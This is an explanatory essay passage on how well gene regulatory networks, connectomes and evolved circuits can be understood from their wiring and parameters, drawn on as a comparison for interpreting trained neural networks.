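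Peter, Faure and Davidson (2012), in *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development*, turned the map into a computer model. It treats every gene as either on or off and gives each one a rule such as this:

A is on if B and C were both on three hours ago and D was off two hours ago; otherwise A is off.

About three hours pass between the activation of one gene and the activation of the next gene it controls, an interval Davidson's laboratory had calculated earlier from measured rates of production and breakdown. The model starts with the substances the mother leaves in the egg and accounts for which cells touch. It then applies the rules for each hour up to 30 hours after fertilisation, in four regions of the embryo.

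In slides from a 2013 talk, *Encoded Network Logic for Embryonic Development*, Davidson reports that the model gave the right pattern in 130 of 132 combinations of gene and region. The two errors were in the genes *brn1/2/4* and *wnt8*, and the Node's *The in silico metamorphosis of the best known metazoan GRN* (2012) suggests that both probably have undiscovered inputs. The model no longer fit the observed patterns when the researchers changed the delay from three hours to four.

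They also used the model to simulate experiments that had been done on real embryos. In 1935, Sven Hörstadius had transplanted micromeres to the top of an embryo, where they caused a complete second gut to grow. When the modellers gave the simulated cells at the top the substances that make micromeres, the surrounding cells switched on the genes for mesoderm and for two kinds of endoderm, in three successive rings, as in the real experiment.

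The researchers built the rules from experiments on the same species and already knew the patterns they hoped to reproduce, so this was not a blind test. But each rule describes only the immediate causes of one gene's activity, and a badly wrong map would be unlikely to produce so many correct patterns. The model also comes close to what Gurushankar and Grover require of an explanation, because it is short, with one rule for each gene, and people can use it to predict the effects of an intervention. It covers only the switching of genes on and off in part of an embryo during its first 30 hours, and Davidson thought that other kinds of control might matter more later in development.

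A more recent model of an early sea squirt embryo passed a harder test. Normal 16-cell embryos do not activate the gene *Nodal*. *A digital twin reproducing gene regulatory network dynamics of early Ciona embryos* derives a logical rule for this gene and reports that several treatments activated it at the 16-cell stage, in the patterns the rule predicted.

### Inferring the links from gene activity

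Because experiments on individual genes are slow, biologists would like to infer a network from recordings of gene activity. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) reports on DREAM5, a contest that tested how well this works. The contestants received the RNA levels of every gene under hundreds of conditions, for *E. coli*, baker's yeast and a simulated network. The organisers disguised the genes' names so that nobody could look up the answers. They then compared the predictions of 35 methods with links known from other evidence.

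The methods recovered far more of the links in *E. coli* and the simulation than in yeast. They rely on the RNA levels of a transcription factor and the genes it controls rising and falling together. Marbach and colleagues found that this holds in *E. coli* but not in yeast, probably because more of the regulation in yeast happens after the RNA is made. A factor's RNA level may therefore be a poor guide to how much of its protein is active. The comparison was not entirely fair, because biologists knew fewer of the true links in yeast. Researchers had also altered a specific transcription factor in only 3 of the 537 yeast measurements, compared with 67 of 806 for *E. coli*.

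Even in *E. coli*, feed-forward loops were hard to distinguish from simple chains with these methods. If X controls Y and Y controls Z, X and Z rise and fall together even if X has no direct effect on Z. Methods that detected the direct link from X to Z well in feed-forward loops tended to add false links to chains, while methods that handled chains well missed real links in loops. Experiments that deleted or overproduced a transcription factor made the genes it controls easier to identify.

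Averaging all the contestants' rankings gave more consistent results than any single method. At a cutoff of 1,688 links for *E. coli*, about half of the predictions that could be checked were already known. The researchers tested 53 new ones in the laboratory and found support for 23. Results varied greatly between regulators. For PurR, which helps control how the cell makes some of the building blocks of DNA, 10 of 12 predictions were supported. For RhaR, which controls the digestion of the sugar rhamnose, none were, and none of the recorded conditions had specifically tested rhamnose digestion. Most of the contestants' difficulties came from missing data, because they lacked measurements of protein activity, enough deliberate changes and some of the relevant conditions.

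### Adding links to a living network

Isalan and colleagues tested how a network responds to new links. They joined the promoter of one *E. coli* regulator to the coding region of another, so that whatever switched on the first gene also produced the second protein. They put each of 598 combinations into bacteria on small rings of DNA called plasmids, leaving the original network intact. The bacteria tolerated about 95 percent of the combinations, and 84 percent had little or no effect on growth. One combination helped the bacteria survive an hour at 50 °C.

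This tolerance makes the network harder to study, because an experimenter learns very little from a change that has no visible effect. Some of the new links should have created positive feedback, in which a gene increases its own activity, and others negative feedback, in which a gene reduces it. On average, activity did not differ significantly between the two groups. Isalan and colleagues therefore concluded that Alon's approach of breaking a network down into small motifs may be useful only in some cases. They also warned that the large number of plasmid copies in each cell might have created unintended interactions.

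However, growth is a crude measure. In *The propagation of perturbations in rewired bacterial gene networks*, Baumstark, Hänzelmann and colleagues (2015) recorded the activity of nearly 4,000 genes in 85 of these strains. Some new links changed nothing, while one changed the activity of about 70 percent of the genes, and that strain grew faster than normal bacteria. Two other links raised the RNA level of the regulator *fis* about 17-fold, but one changed the activity of 562 genes and the other of just one. A biologist who knew only how much *fis* had increased could not have predicted either result.

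Baumstark and colleagues could nevertheless describe the responses with about 20 underlying states. In the largest group, the bacteria made more of the machinery for building proteins, and the activity of three genes accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in this response. Adding certain amino acids to the broth produced much the same state. Because many different changes can push the cell into one of a few states, its behaviour is easier to summarise but harder to trace back to a cause.

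New regulatory links may evolve in a similarly orderly way. *Transcription Factor Promiscuity Drives Regulatory Rewiring and Evolvability in Gene Networks* (Taylor and Rice, 2026) reviews experiments in which a soil bacterium evolved new regulatory links in the laboratory. Some transcription factors consistently took on new roles before others.

### When other genes hide a loss

Removing genes can reveal as little as adding links. *Compensatory gene expression potentially rescues impaired brain development in Kit mutant mice* notes that about two-thirds of the mouse genes tested produced no prominent defect when researchers disabled both copies. Some of those genes may matter only in conditions that laboratory mice never encounter. In other cases, different genes become more active and take over, which biologists call genetic compensation. Language models can also partly compensate for a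 removed component, which is called self-repair.

In one simple case, mice without the protein RPL22 still make proteins normally. *Genetic compensation* explains that RPL22 usually holds down the activity of a closely related gene, which becomes more active when researchers remove RPL22.

When researchers used a chemical to block production of the protein Egfl7 in zebrafish embryos, the embryos developed severe blood vessel defects, but when they disabled the gene itself, the embryos looked normal. *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* points out that the mutant embryos were resistant to the chemical, which would not be explained if the chemical had caused the defects through a side effect. According to *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model*, genes for related proteins called Emilins had become more active in the mutants but not in the chemically treated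 embryos.

The trigger in such cases seems to be the faulty RNA rather than the missing protein. The cell destroys RNA copied from a damaged gene, and the fragments increase the activity of genes with similar sequences. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (2026) identifies a protein, ILF3, that connects the two steps. Researchers have reported this response in fish, worms, silkworms, mice and human cells, but *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* (2026) found no sign of it in wild yeast.

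Better measurements solve only part of this problem. A biologist who measured the expression of every gene would notice the increase in Emilins and would not dismiss *egfl7* as useless. But the mutant would still show how the fish develops without the gene, rather than what the gene does in a normal fish. To learn that, the biologist has to remove the protein before the compensation begins, or block the compensation as well.

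### Predicting the effect of a change

If neural networks could predict the effects of altering a gene, biologists might not need a map of the gene regulatory network. Several groups have trained models on the gene activity of millions of cells to make such predictions. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with methods too simple to represent much biology.

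Their first test used an experiment in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs together, in human cancer cells. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the rest. The rival method used only the single changes. On a logarithmic scale of gene activity, it predicted

effect of A and B together = effect of A alone + effect of B alone

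If A doubles the activity of a third gene and B triples it, the prediction for both together is a sixfold increase. All seven models had substantially larger errors than predictions made this way.

The sum cannot predict interactions, where two changes together have an unexpected effect. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair of changes and a measured gene. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from an untreated cell. The models also did not consistently beat the average of the training data at predicting the effects of altering genes that were not altered in that data. The best method for this task was a simple linear one that used data from similar experiments in another type of cell.

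These results are stronger evidence against the models than against the possibility of understanding cells. Only about 4 percent of the combinations showed a detectable interaction, so for most pairs of changes the effects roughly add up, as Simon would expect in a nearly decomposable system. The study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and noise may have hidden weaker interactions.

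Other groups have reached similar conclusions. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) present a simple method that beats the best deep-learning models. *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets. Researchers have since used several benchmarks to look for measures of success on which the large models do better, and a 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the matter as unsettled. Later that year, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a simple method matched or beat deep models on four datasets. Its task was slightly different, since the method had to predict how a new group of cells would respond to a treatment already tested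 on others.

### What perfect data would not solve

If biologists could measure every protein in every cell and alter any gene at will, they could see which transcription factors are active in yeast and test directly whether one gene regulates another. They would still have to choose which experiments to do. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which can form about 200 million pairs, and the effect of altering any pair may depend on the cell's type and surroundings. Even if biologists tested every pair, they would then have to find the rules that explain the results.

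They would also have to give up the idea that each gene has one fixed effect. The two strains with extra *fis* responded differently because the effect of a regulator depends on what the rest of the cell is doing. More precise measurements would help biologists describe this dependence but not remove it.

Even a correct and complete set of rules can be too complex for a person to follow. The sea urchin model has only about 50 genes, each either on or off, and its makers wrote every rule. Yet in Caltech's 2012 announcement of the model, Peter said it is almost impossible for a person to fully understand each gene's role in such a network without a computer.

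## Nervous systems whose wiring is known

Unlike the makers of the sea urchin model, neuroscientists who map a nervous system usually know the connections but not the rules. They cut preserved tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Most connections are chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a neurotransmitter, which makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The images show how many synapses join two cells, but they do not directly show how strong the synapses are or whether they excite or inhibit. Neurons also differ from one another much more than the 6502's transistors do, so a connectome might reveal much less than the chip's netlist did.

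### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that this map had a major gap among the ventral cord neurons. It also argues that wiring diagrams are probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

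Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the map predicts the signals neurons send one another. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still under a microscope, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head.

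In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The results for many other pairs were inconclusive. But a large share of the directly wired pairs passed the opposite test, showing that stimulating one neuron reliably had no effect on the other.

A signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, so the researchers simulated the whole network to find out what responses the wiring should produce. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from the genes active in each cell. Neurons that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more, but the overall match was poor. They measured it with

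*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than assigning every pair the average response scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. The researchers then used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections. The match improved but was still poor, so wrong guesses about strengths and signs could not be the only problem.

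Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate outside synapses. They release substances, including small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, that drift to any nearby cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it, including three types that the simulation predicted would not. Those three types responded weakly or not at all in mutant worms with a defect in releasing these substances. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that reliably communicated in normal worms and reliably did not in the mutants, and they think the true number is higher.

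Signals matched the wiring better in the mutants than in normal worms, but the match was still poor. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the simulation's simplified equations, differences between individual worms, or changes in a worm's internal state. The same stimulus to the same neuron did not always produce a response. The engineered worms were also less healthy than wild ones and moved much more slowly. None of this accounts for the directly wired pairs that showed no response, since that result does not depend on a simulation.

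The measured signals also predicted better than the wiring did which neurons rise and fall together without stimulation. Modellers can now check simulated responses against the atlas, as *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* does for neurons that control forward and backward movement. The worm's small size may make it an extreme case, because neuropeptides have to drift much further in a large brain.

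### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Even a circuit with very few neurons can be hard to understand from its wiring. The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach movements of crabs and lobsters. Some of its cells produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in bursts, in a fixed order, about every 1.5 seconds. Neuroscientists have known for decades how these cells connect.

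Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simplified the circuit to three model neurons, a pacemaker and two followers called LP and PY, joined by seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. The versions differed in their ion channels, the pores in a cell's membrane that determine how it fires. Each of the four synapses onto the pacemaker and LP could have five strengths, from zero to overwhelming, and each of the three onto PY could have six. The researchers simulated every combination:

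(5 × 5 × 6) × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20 percent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of every burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, all 15 features were within the natural range. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and the strengths of most synapses covered the whole range tested. Two circuits had nearly the same rhythm even though all the synapse strengths that the researchers compared differed at least threefold.

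Biologists call this degeneracy, which means that structurally different arrangements produce the same function. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives the genetic code as the classic example, since several codons can stand for one amino acid.

These circuits also vary between real animals. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of their important properties differ two- to sixfold. Random search produces similar variety in model circuits. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes artificially evolved circuits that produced very similar pyloric rhythms, even though seven of their 15 settings ranged over more than 94 percent of the allowed values.

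Degeneracy means an investigator cannot work backwards from a behaviour to the settings that produce it. It also makes it risky to average measurements from many animals, as neuroscientists often do to remove what they regard as noise. If each animal has its own working combination of settings, the average may describe a circuit that no animal has and that might not work.

The wiring did not determine the behaviour either. Prinz and colleagues found circuits with exactly the same synapse strengths that produced very different rhythms because their neurons differed. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) started from 100 different working circuits in a similar model and found that the rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves. This limits what a connectome can predict, because it records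 the synapses and leaves out most of what makes one neuron fire differently from another.

But nearly all the working circuits shared some features. The synapse from LP to PY had to be weak, as it is in real animals, and the speed of the rhythm depended mostly on the pacemaker. A biologist can thus explain much about the circuit without knowing the exact settings in any one lobster.

Those settings matter more when conditions change. Marder reports that crabs' pyloric rhythms survive large changes in temperature and acidity but "crash" under extreme ones. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* notes that circuits with the same normal rhythm crash in different ways. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the normal rhythm alone.

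Trained networks can also be degenerate. According to *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, networks can reach the same loss on a task and still differ in their connections, internal activity and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. This is much less of a difficulty for understanding any single network, because its owners can read its weights instead of inferring them from its behaviour. But they cannot assume that an explanation of one network will fit another that does the same job.

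### How many neurons to record

Recordings might reveal the properties of individual neurons that a connectome doesn't show. Nobody can yet record every neuron in most brains, so researchers need to know how many recordings are enough.

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied this with pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a teacher network stood for a brain. A student network had the same wiring but was not given the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. The researchers trained the student to reproduce the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest. They used several teachers, including two based on fruit fly connectomes.

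Recordings from a small number of neurons let the student model predict the others far better than chance. Without the wiring, a student model could match the recorded neurons and still fail to predict the unrecorded ones. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, and not on the total number of neurons. If a thousand neurons always rise and fall together, their activity has one dimension, and recording one neuron is enough to predict the rest.

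Small nervous systems may need relatively few recordings. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that the reliably measurable activity of *C. elegans* has about 30 dimensions, and that of a zebrafish hundreds, which is less than a thousandth of its number of neurons. For mice, its estimates range from about 10,000 to a million. The mouse estimates rise as researchers record more cells, so a large brain may still need a great many recordings.

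The student also used the same kind of equations as the teacher, so only the numbers in them had to be fitted. No neuroscientist has that advantage. When Randi and colleagues fitted the worm's connections to its measured signals, the match stayed poor, probably in part because their equations left out neuropeptides.

### Two successful models of the fruit fly

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has provided the best evidence that wiring can go a long way. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's central brain, joined by some 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same simple properties. Its voltage *v* drifts back to a resting value *v*₀ unless input *g* pushes it away:

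τ d*v*/d*t* = (*v*₀ − *v*) + *g*

When a connected neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if that neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The change fades within milliseconds. Software predicts which type each neuron is from images of its synapses. If *v* rises 7 millivolts above rest, the receiving neuron fires and resets. About 160 excitatory synapses must therefore deliver a signal at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. The researchers adjusted only the 0.275 figure and took all the other numbers from earlier work.

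They then activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar. As in a real fly, this activated MN9, a neuron that helps extend the proboscis, or feeding tube. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the measured wiring.

A larger test covered 106 types of cell in the brain's feeding region. The simulation predicted that 11 of them would activate MN9. The researchers switched on each type in living flies with light, and 10 of the 11 made the proboscis extend. So did 4 of the 95 types predicted to have no effect. The simulation was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Always predicting no effect would have been right for 92 types, so the 10 correct predictions out of 11 are much stronger evidence that the simulation works.

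Across all their experiments, Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91 percent agreed with the results. Without the test of 106 types, 84 percent did. Some of the predictions were new. Researchers had thought that one class of taste neuron attracts flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the simulation it inhibited MN9. When the team activated these neurons in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often for weak sugar but not for strong sugar, as the simulation had predicted.

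The simulation also helped to explain why one group of touch-sensitive neurons on the antenna strongly activates a neuron that triggers grooming, while a second group does not. Both groups connect directly to that neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancelled the second group's signal, and silencing them removed the difference. Nobody had yet tested those three neurons in a fly.

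Most of the failures had plausible causes. In the simulation, a neuron that receives no input never fires, so inhibiting it has no effect. This may be why the simulation missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Another missed type, Usnea, probably relies on neuropeptides.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, filled in the missing properties by training. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. All cells of a type shared the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome. They set these numbers by gradient descent, training the model to estimate motion in film clips.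 They used no recordings of neurons in training, so they could compare the finished model with 26 published studies of real neurons.

They trained 50 copies from different starting points and focused on the ten that estimated motion best. Experiments had already established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark. The median of the ten models was correct for all 32, and the best single model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark edges.

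But even the wiring and the task together did not always determine how a cell would behave. Real cells of the subtype T4c respond to upward motion. In the 50 models, they responded to upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and no particular direction in the rest. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The correct models were only slightly better at detecting motion, so someone who knew nothing about real T4c cells would have had little reason to reject the downward ones. However, when the researchers kept only the models with the correct T4c response, two other types of cell in those models also responded as the real cells do.

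Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked because each fly neuron connects to relatively few others. To test this, they built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, copied only the wiring into new networks and trained these on the same task. The median correlation between matching neurons in the two networks was 0.85 when the original had 10 percent of all possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80 percent. When the copy also received rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the network was. Most artificial networks are dense, so a map of their connections alone would reveal very little about them, but their weights give the exact connection strengths.

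### A simulated fly with a nerve cord and a body

The connectome that Shiu and colleagues used did not include the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. In 2026, two teams published connectomes that each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single adult fly, one female and one male. *The cyborg fly* (2026) draws on both.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated all 172,433 neurons in the female's connectome with the same parameter values as Shiu and colleagues. They chose 15 pathways with a known role in behaviour and wrote down the criteria for success in advance. To pass, a pathway also had to fail in a control network in which every neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but had different partners. Seven pathways passed, including those for tasting sugar and for escaping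 an approaching object. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least about 2 percent of its target's input synapses.

Several of the failures had specific causes. The giant fibre, a neuron that should make the fly jump, could not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron in the simulation. In a real fly, the two neurons are also joined by an electrical synapse, through which current flows directly from cell to cell, but the connectome does not record it. The pathway worked once the researchers added a substitute by hand. Some steering neurons turn the fly by reducing activity on one side of the body, but the simulated network started with no activity to reduce.

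The largest error concerned smell. In a real fly, 5 to 10 percent of the neurons called Kenyon cells respond to an odour, but in the simulation 68 percent did, and most continued to fire after the odour was gone. The main cause was that the simulation made one class of synapse far too strong. Another cell, which inhibits Kenyon cells in real flies, excited them in the simulation because the software had predicted the wrong neurotransmitter for it. Minnick and colleagues brought the activity close to the natural range by reducing the overly strong synapses to 15 percent of their original strength, but they could choose that figure only because other researchers had recorded from real Kenyon cells.

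They also connected the network to a simulated body and let it look for food odours behind walls. The fly reached 95 percent of the 32 odour sources, compared with 18 percent for the control network. The researchers wrote the steering rule, which makes this result less remarkable. The rule turns the body according to the difference in odour between left and right, and the brain supplies only a number for how attractive the odour is. When they removed the brain region that produces this number and fixed the number at a suitable value, the fly still found every source in a smaller test. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show that the wiring computes the turn.

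Training the link between brain and body makes such a demonstration even harder to interpret. Minnick and colleagues describe a study in which researchers connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained the part that translated between them. The body walked like a fly, although a worm's nervous system contains no instructions for walking on six legs. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses a fly's own connectome as the architecture of a controller for its body. Such a result supports a claim about the wiring only if the same training fails with different wiring.

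Some researchers expect to simulate much larger brains. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) looks ahead ten years to a simulated primate based on its connectome, but notes that earlier attempts have shown both the power and the limits of this approach. Others have predicted the activity of mouse neurons without using a wiring diagram. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a network trained on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films, which could predict how neurons would respond to new films. Like AlphaGenome, such a network is itself opaque, and its parts, unlike those of the fly models, do not correspond to the brain's cells.

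### What a connectome leaves out

Litwin-Kumar and Turaga (2019), in *Constraining computational models using electron microscopy wiring diagrams*, warned that even a complete connectome leaves many of a model's parameters unknown. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, propose inferring them from the molecular structure of synapses. They argue that two synapses can look alike but behave differently, because a synapse's strength also depends on which molecules it contains and how they are arranged. Microscopes can now show many of these molecules, and the cost is falling fast.

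The group would train a program to translate such images into the numbers a simulation needs and to estimate the uncertainty in each. Training it requires tissue in which someone has both measured how the cells respond and imaged their molecules, but standard collections of such paired data do not yet exist. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where researchers can control the light going in and record the signals coming out. They say that if the method fails even there, the whole research effort fails.

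A neural network's owners already have these numbers, which is the advantage Olah noted over neuroscience:

| What a simulation needs | In a connectome | In a weight file with its architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Which units connect | Yes, apart from tracing errors | Yes |
| How strong each connection is | Roughly, from synapse counts | Exactly |
| Whether it excites or inhibits | A prediction, sometimes wrong | The sign of the weight |
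| How each unit responds to its input | No | Yes |
| Signals outside the connections | No | There are none |
| How connections change with the system's state | No | Weights normally stay fixed while the network runs |

If Kording and colleagues succeed, neuroscientists will have a simulation that they can run, record and alter, which is roughly what the owners of a trained neural network start with. They will still have to find out how it works. Shiu and colleagues could do this for feeding partly because they knew which neurons detect sugar and which move the proboscis. They also had fairly few neurons to search between those two groups, since even a strong sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 simulated neurons.

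## How the method of optimization affects internal structure

Evolution produced a feeding circuit in the fruit fly that researchers could trace through a few hundred neurons, whereas Thompson's evolutionary search produced an electronic circuit with no evident modules. The argument from biology is that all searches that reward only performance are the same kind of process, so evolution and gradient descent should produce similar internal structures. Experimenters can test this by changing one condition of the search while keeping the task the same, then comparing the resulting structures.

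### Goals that change but share parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, the systems biologist known for network motifs, evolved simulated logic circuits with four binary inputs. One goal was to compute

G₁ = (*x* ⊕ *y*) AND (*z* ⊕ *w*)

G₁ is 1 when *x* differs from *y* and *z* differs from *w*. When this goal stayed fixed, evolution mostly produced tangled circuits that gave the right answers without making the two comparisons in separate places. In other runs, the goal kept switching between G₁ and

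G₂ = (*x* ⊕ *y*) OR (*z* ⊕ *w*)

These runs produced modular circuits, with one module for each comparison and a small final part that combined the results. Kashtan and Alon called the goals in these runs modularly varying, because they share sub-goals and differ only in how they combine them. After a switch, a few mutations are enough to adapt a modular circuit because only its final part needs to change, whereas a tangled circuit may need changes throughout.

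A fixed goal can also destroy existing modularity. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* notes that even a network that starts out modular quickly evolves connections that make it fitter and less modular. These connections act as shortcuts between modules, which are worth having if the task never changes.

It is unclear how much of the modularity in nature comes from changing goals. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) reports that bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks. But it adds that nobody knows how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they do so often enough to explain the modularity seen in nature. The effect also depends on the details of the simulation. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory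 Networks*, simulated gene networks had to adapt to alternating targets, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the relevant genes had to change.

### A cost for connections

Clune and his co-authors tested a simpler explanation, that networks become modular because connections are expensive. They measured modularity with a common score, *Q*. A program looks for the division into modules that gives the highest value of

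*Q* = (share of connections inside modules) − (share expected from random wiring)

Suppose a network has two equal modules, with 10 connections inside each and one between them. About 95 percent of its connections are inside modules, compared with 50 percent for random wiring, so *Q* is about 0.45. *Q* cannot exceed 0.5 for a network with two equal modules.

The task came from the research on varying goals, but here the goal never changed. A network received the state of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both sides contained one of certain patterns. In half of the runs, selection rewarded only correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured networks with short connections, although this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

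After 25,000 generations, the median modularity score *Q* was 0.18 for networks selected for performance alone and 0.42 for those selected with a connection cost as well. The most modular division of the network separated the left inputs from the right ones in 56 percent of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the runs without one. In 39 percent of the runs with a cost, the network contained one unit that gave the correct answer for the left side and another that gave it for the right, so an investigator could read these intermediate answers directly from single units. No network selected for performance alone had such a pair.

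The median network evolved with the penalty answered correctly for all 256 possible inputs, while the median network evolved without it was right 98 percent of the time. When the researchers moved networks with perfect scores to a task of detecting whether *either* side contained a pattern, those evolved with the penalty typically adapted in 3 generations and the others in 65.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Both tangled and modular networks could perform perfectly, so a search that scored only performance did not favor either kind. This is a good explanation of why such searches often produce tangled networks.

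However, a high *Q* does not guarantee that the modules correspond to sub-tasks. The connection cost also raised modularity, though less, on a task that required combining information from all the inputs and had no natural sub-tasks. The networks were tiny and produced by an evolutionary algorithm, so the experiment does not show how the same cost would affect a large network trained by gradient descent.

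Connections between neurons take energy to build and use, and several studies suggest that evolution has kept the total length of wiring in animal nervous systems close to a minimum. Gene networks may face a similar limit, since only so many transcription factors can attach near one gene. Ordinary neural network training has no comparable limit. It usually starts with every possible connection between neighbouring layers and rarely reduces a weight to exactly zero. In this respect, a trained network may be more tangled than a brain, so the comparison with biology could make trained networks seem easier to understand than they are.

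### A skull drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture. Both are compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which draw one pixel at a time. They take the pixel's coordinates *x* and *y* and its distance from the centre, *d* = √(*x*² + *y*²), and output its hue, saturation and brightness. The activation function *f* varies from neuron to neuron. For instance, a neuron that applies a bell curve to *x* responds equally to *x* and −*x*, so its pattern is symmetric, and one that applies a sine wave produces a repeating pattern.

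A CPPN only ever receives the pixels of one picture as inputs, so researchers can display a neuron's response to every input as another picture. This lets them see everything each neuron does, which is impossible for a language model.

One of the two networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next 15. The software mutated the networks that generated the chosen pictures, occasionally adding neurons and connections. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had published. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull, although nobody had set a target.

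Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to produce the same colours. The resulting skull looks identical, but the two networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the 12 layers before the output show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only in the finished picture.

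The researchers also gradually raised or lowered one weight at a time and redrew the picture after each change. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in a way that had no obvious meaning and usually broke its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation, and the opposite a unified factored representation. The trained network's structure is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. Fracture would make reverse engineering slower because an explanation of one piece would not cover the others, and entanglement would make ablations harder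 to interpret.

They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations in large models too. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake. Such errors fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it, since a model can fail for many other reasons. Correct answers would not refute it either, because the network trained to draw the skull produced the right image despite its fractured entangled representation.

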